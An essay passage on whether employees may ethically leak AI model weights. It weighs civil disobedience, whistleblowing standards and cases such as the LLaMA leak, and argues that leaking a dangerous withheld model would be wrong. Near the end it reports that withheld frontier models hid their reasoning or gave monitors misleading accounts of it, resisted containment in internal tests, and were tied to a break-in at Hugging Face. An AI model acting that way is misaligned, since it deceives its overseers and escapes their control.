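The comparison fails more seriously because the acts have different purposes. Protesters who block a road want to persuade the public, who can still decide against them after they leave, whereas someone who posts a model online doesn't need to persuade anybody. The encyclopedia classes leaks as "uncivil disobedience", along with sabotage and the rescue of laboratory animals. That label doesn't make a leak wrong, but it means the leaker has to justify the act by its results instead of appealing to people's respect for Rosa Parks.

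In one way, leaking from a company is easier to justify than breaking a law. Philosophers worry about disobedience in a democracy mainly because citizens made the laws together, and citizens had no say in Meta's rule that people apply for access to LLaMA. But llamanon had no public mandate either, and the people who would suffer from a dangerous leak have no more say in it than they had in Meta's decision.

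### Whistleblowing

Lessig, who worries about open weights, was representing a group of OpenAI whistleblowers when he gave his interview. These positions are consistent because revealing what a company has done, as whistleblowers do, is different from distributing its model weights.

In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) sets out three conditions under which a leak of state secrets may be justified. The government must be hiding serious wrongdoing or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should normally try lawful means first, unless these would be useless. The leaker must also take care to limit harm, for instance by choosing recipients carefully and removing names.

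She thinks Snowden can meet the requirement about lawful means even though he didn't complain to his superiors. Others at the National Security Agency had used official channels before him, and the government had harassed them and prosecuted one, Thomas Drake. Snowden also gave his documents to journalists instead of putting them all online.

Weights fit these conditions badly. A reader can't learn what a company did wrong from billions of numbers. The leaker can't cut out the dangerous parts the way an editor can black out a spy's name. A leaker could choose a careful recipient, such as a government testing laboratory, but that wouldn't free the model.

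*The Public Interest Defense* describes a defence that the legal scholar Yochai Benkler has proposed for leakers of government secrets. Leakers would have to use reasonable means to limit the harm, and the government would then have to prove that the harm was specific, imminent and substantial, and outweighed the expected benefits. If a similar rule applied to companies, Meta would have struggled to prove such harm from LLaMA, though the leaker could not easily have named any wrongdoing that the weights exposed.

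Employees who are worried about a model can do a lot without leaking it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Their statements attracted wide attention without giving anyone a dangerous file.

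### LLaMA in 2023

The LLaMA leak is the real case whose results best support freeing a withheld model. People had used somewhat weaker open models for years without recorded disaster, so it was reasonable in March 2023 to expect little harm from LLaMA, and little followed. Hobbyists learned a great deal from it, and the leak probably led Meta to release Llama 2 openly sooner.

The conduct of the leaker, llamanon, is harder to defend. No emergency or hidden wrongdoing excused breaking Meta's terms. Researchers could apply for free access, and anyone else would have had to wait about three months for an equivalent. Presser has a better case, because he had made Meta no promise and had thought about the danger.

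### A discontinued model

Suppose a company switches off an old model that people still use, and an employee has a copy. Scientists can no longer repeat experiments that relied on it, and some users miss the way it wrote. Rebuilding the model wouldn't help them, because the rebuilt one would behave differently.

The usual objections are weaker here than in any of the other cases. The company no longer sells the model, and several years of use are better evidence of its danger than a few weeks of testing. If open models have overtaken it, a criminal gains almost nothing from having it. But an old model can still be dangerous. One that was the best at hacking when it came out may have been withdrawn within a year, before open models caught up, and a leaked copy could lose the safeguards of the hosted version.

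This is a strong case for the company to publish the model or deposit it with a library for later release, but a weaker one for the employee to leak it, since customers and researchers can first ask the company to do either, and the world loses little in the meantime. If the company were about to delete the last copy, secretly keeping one would be much easier to defend than posting it, and would leave time to argue about what to do next.

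### A model whose dangers the company hides

A company that conceals a serious danger gives its employees the best reason to break their promises of secrecy. They should reveal the evidence, such as test results, records of incidents and the messages in which executives decided to hide the danger. If the danger is that the model can help people make weapons, posting the weights would prove it, but would also give everyone that help.

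The company might claim that the documents were forged. An employee could then settle the matter without releasing the model, by letting an independent laboratory or a government institute test it.

The model might instead be dangerous to its own users, for example by manipulating lonely people to keep them paying. Freeing the weights would then add less danger, because the public already uses the model, and would let many outsiders examine how it works. But documents and tests through the ordinary website would usually be enough to expose the harm, so the leaker would still need to explain what the weights would add.

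### A model its own staff think unsafe to release

In November 2026 more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described withheld models to Mills for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future frontier models inside the companies permanently.

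That last possibility makes the argument about power stronger than it was for LLaMA. If the best models never leave two or three companies, everyone else will depend on what those companies choose to do with them. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, so we can't simply assume that the companies can be trusted.

Leaking the weights would still be wrong. It would give a model that experts can't reliably control to people with fewer safeguards and no duty to report what went wrong. Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Marks, who says developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and anyone with the weights could undo even those. Others would lose the months they could have used to prepare. Ordinary people couldn't afford to run the model, so governments and rival companies would gain much of the power.

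The unilateralist's curse is also strongest here. Employees who think the model is dangerous won't leak it, so any leaker is probably one of the minority who think their colleagues are exaggerating. That person might be right, but would endanger everyone if wrong.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models had already caused serious incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. So employees who won't leak a model still have reason to act. They can refuse to work on it, resign publicly as Coxon did, or talk to reporters and regulators, and in each case the company can still delete the weights.
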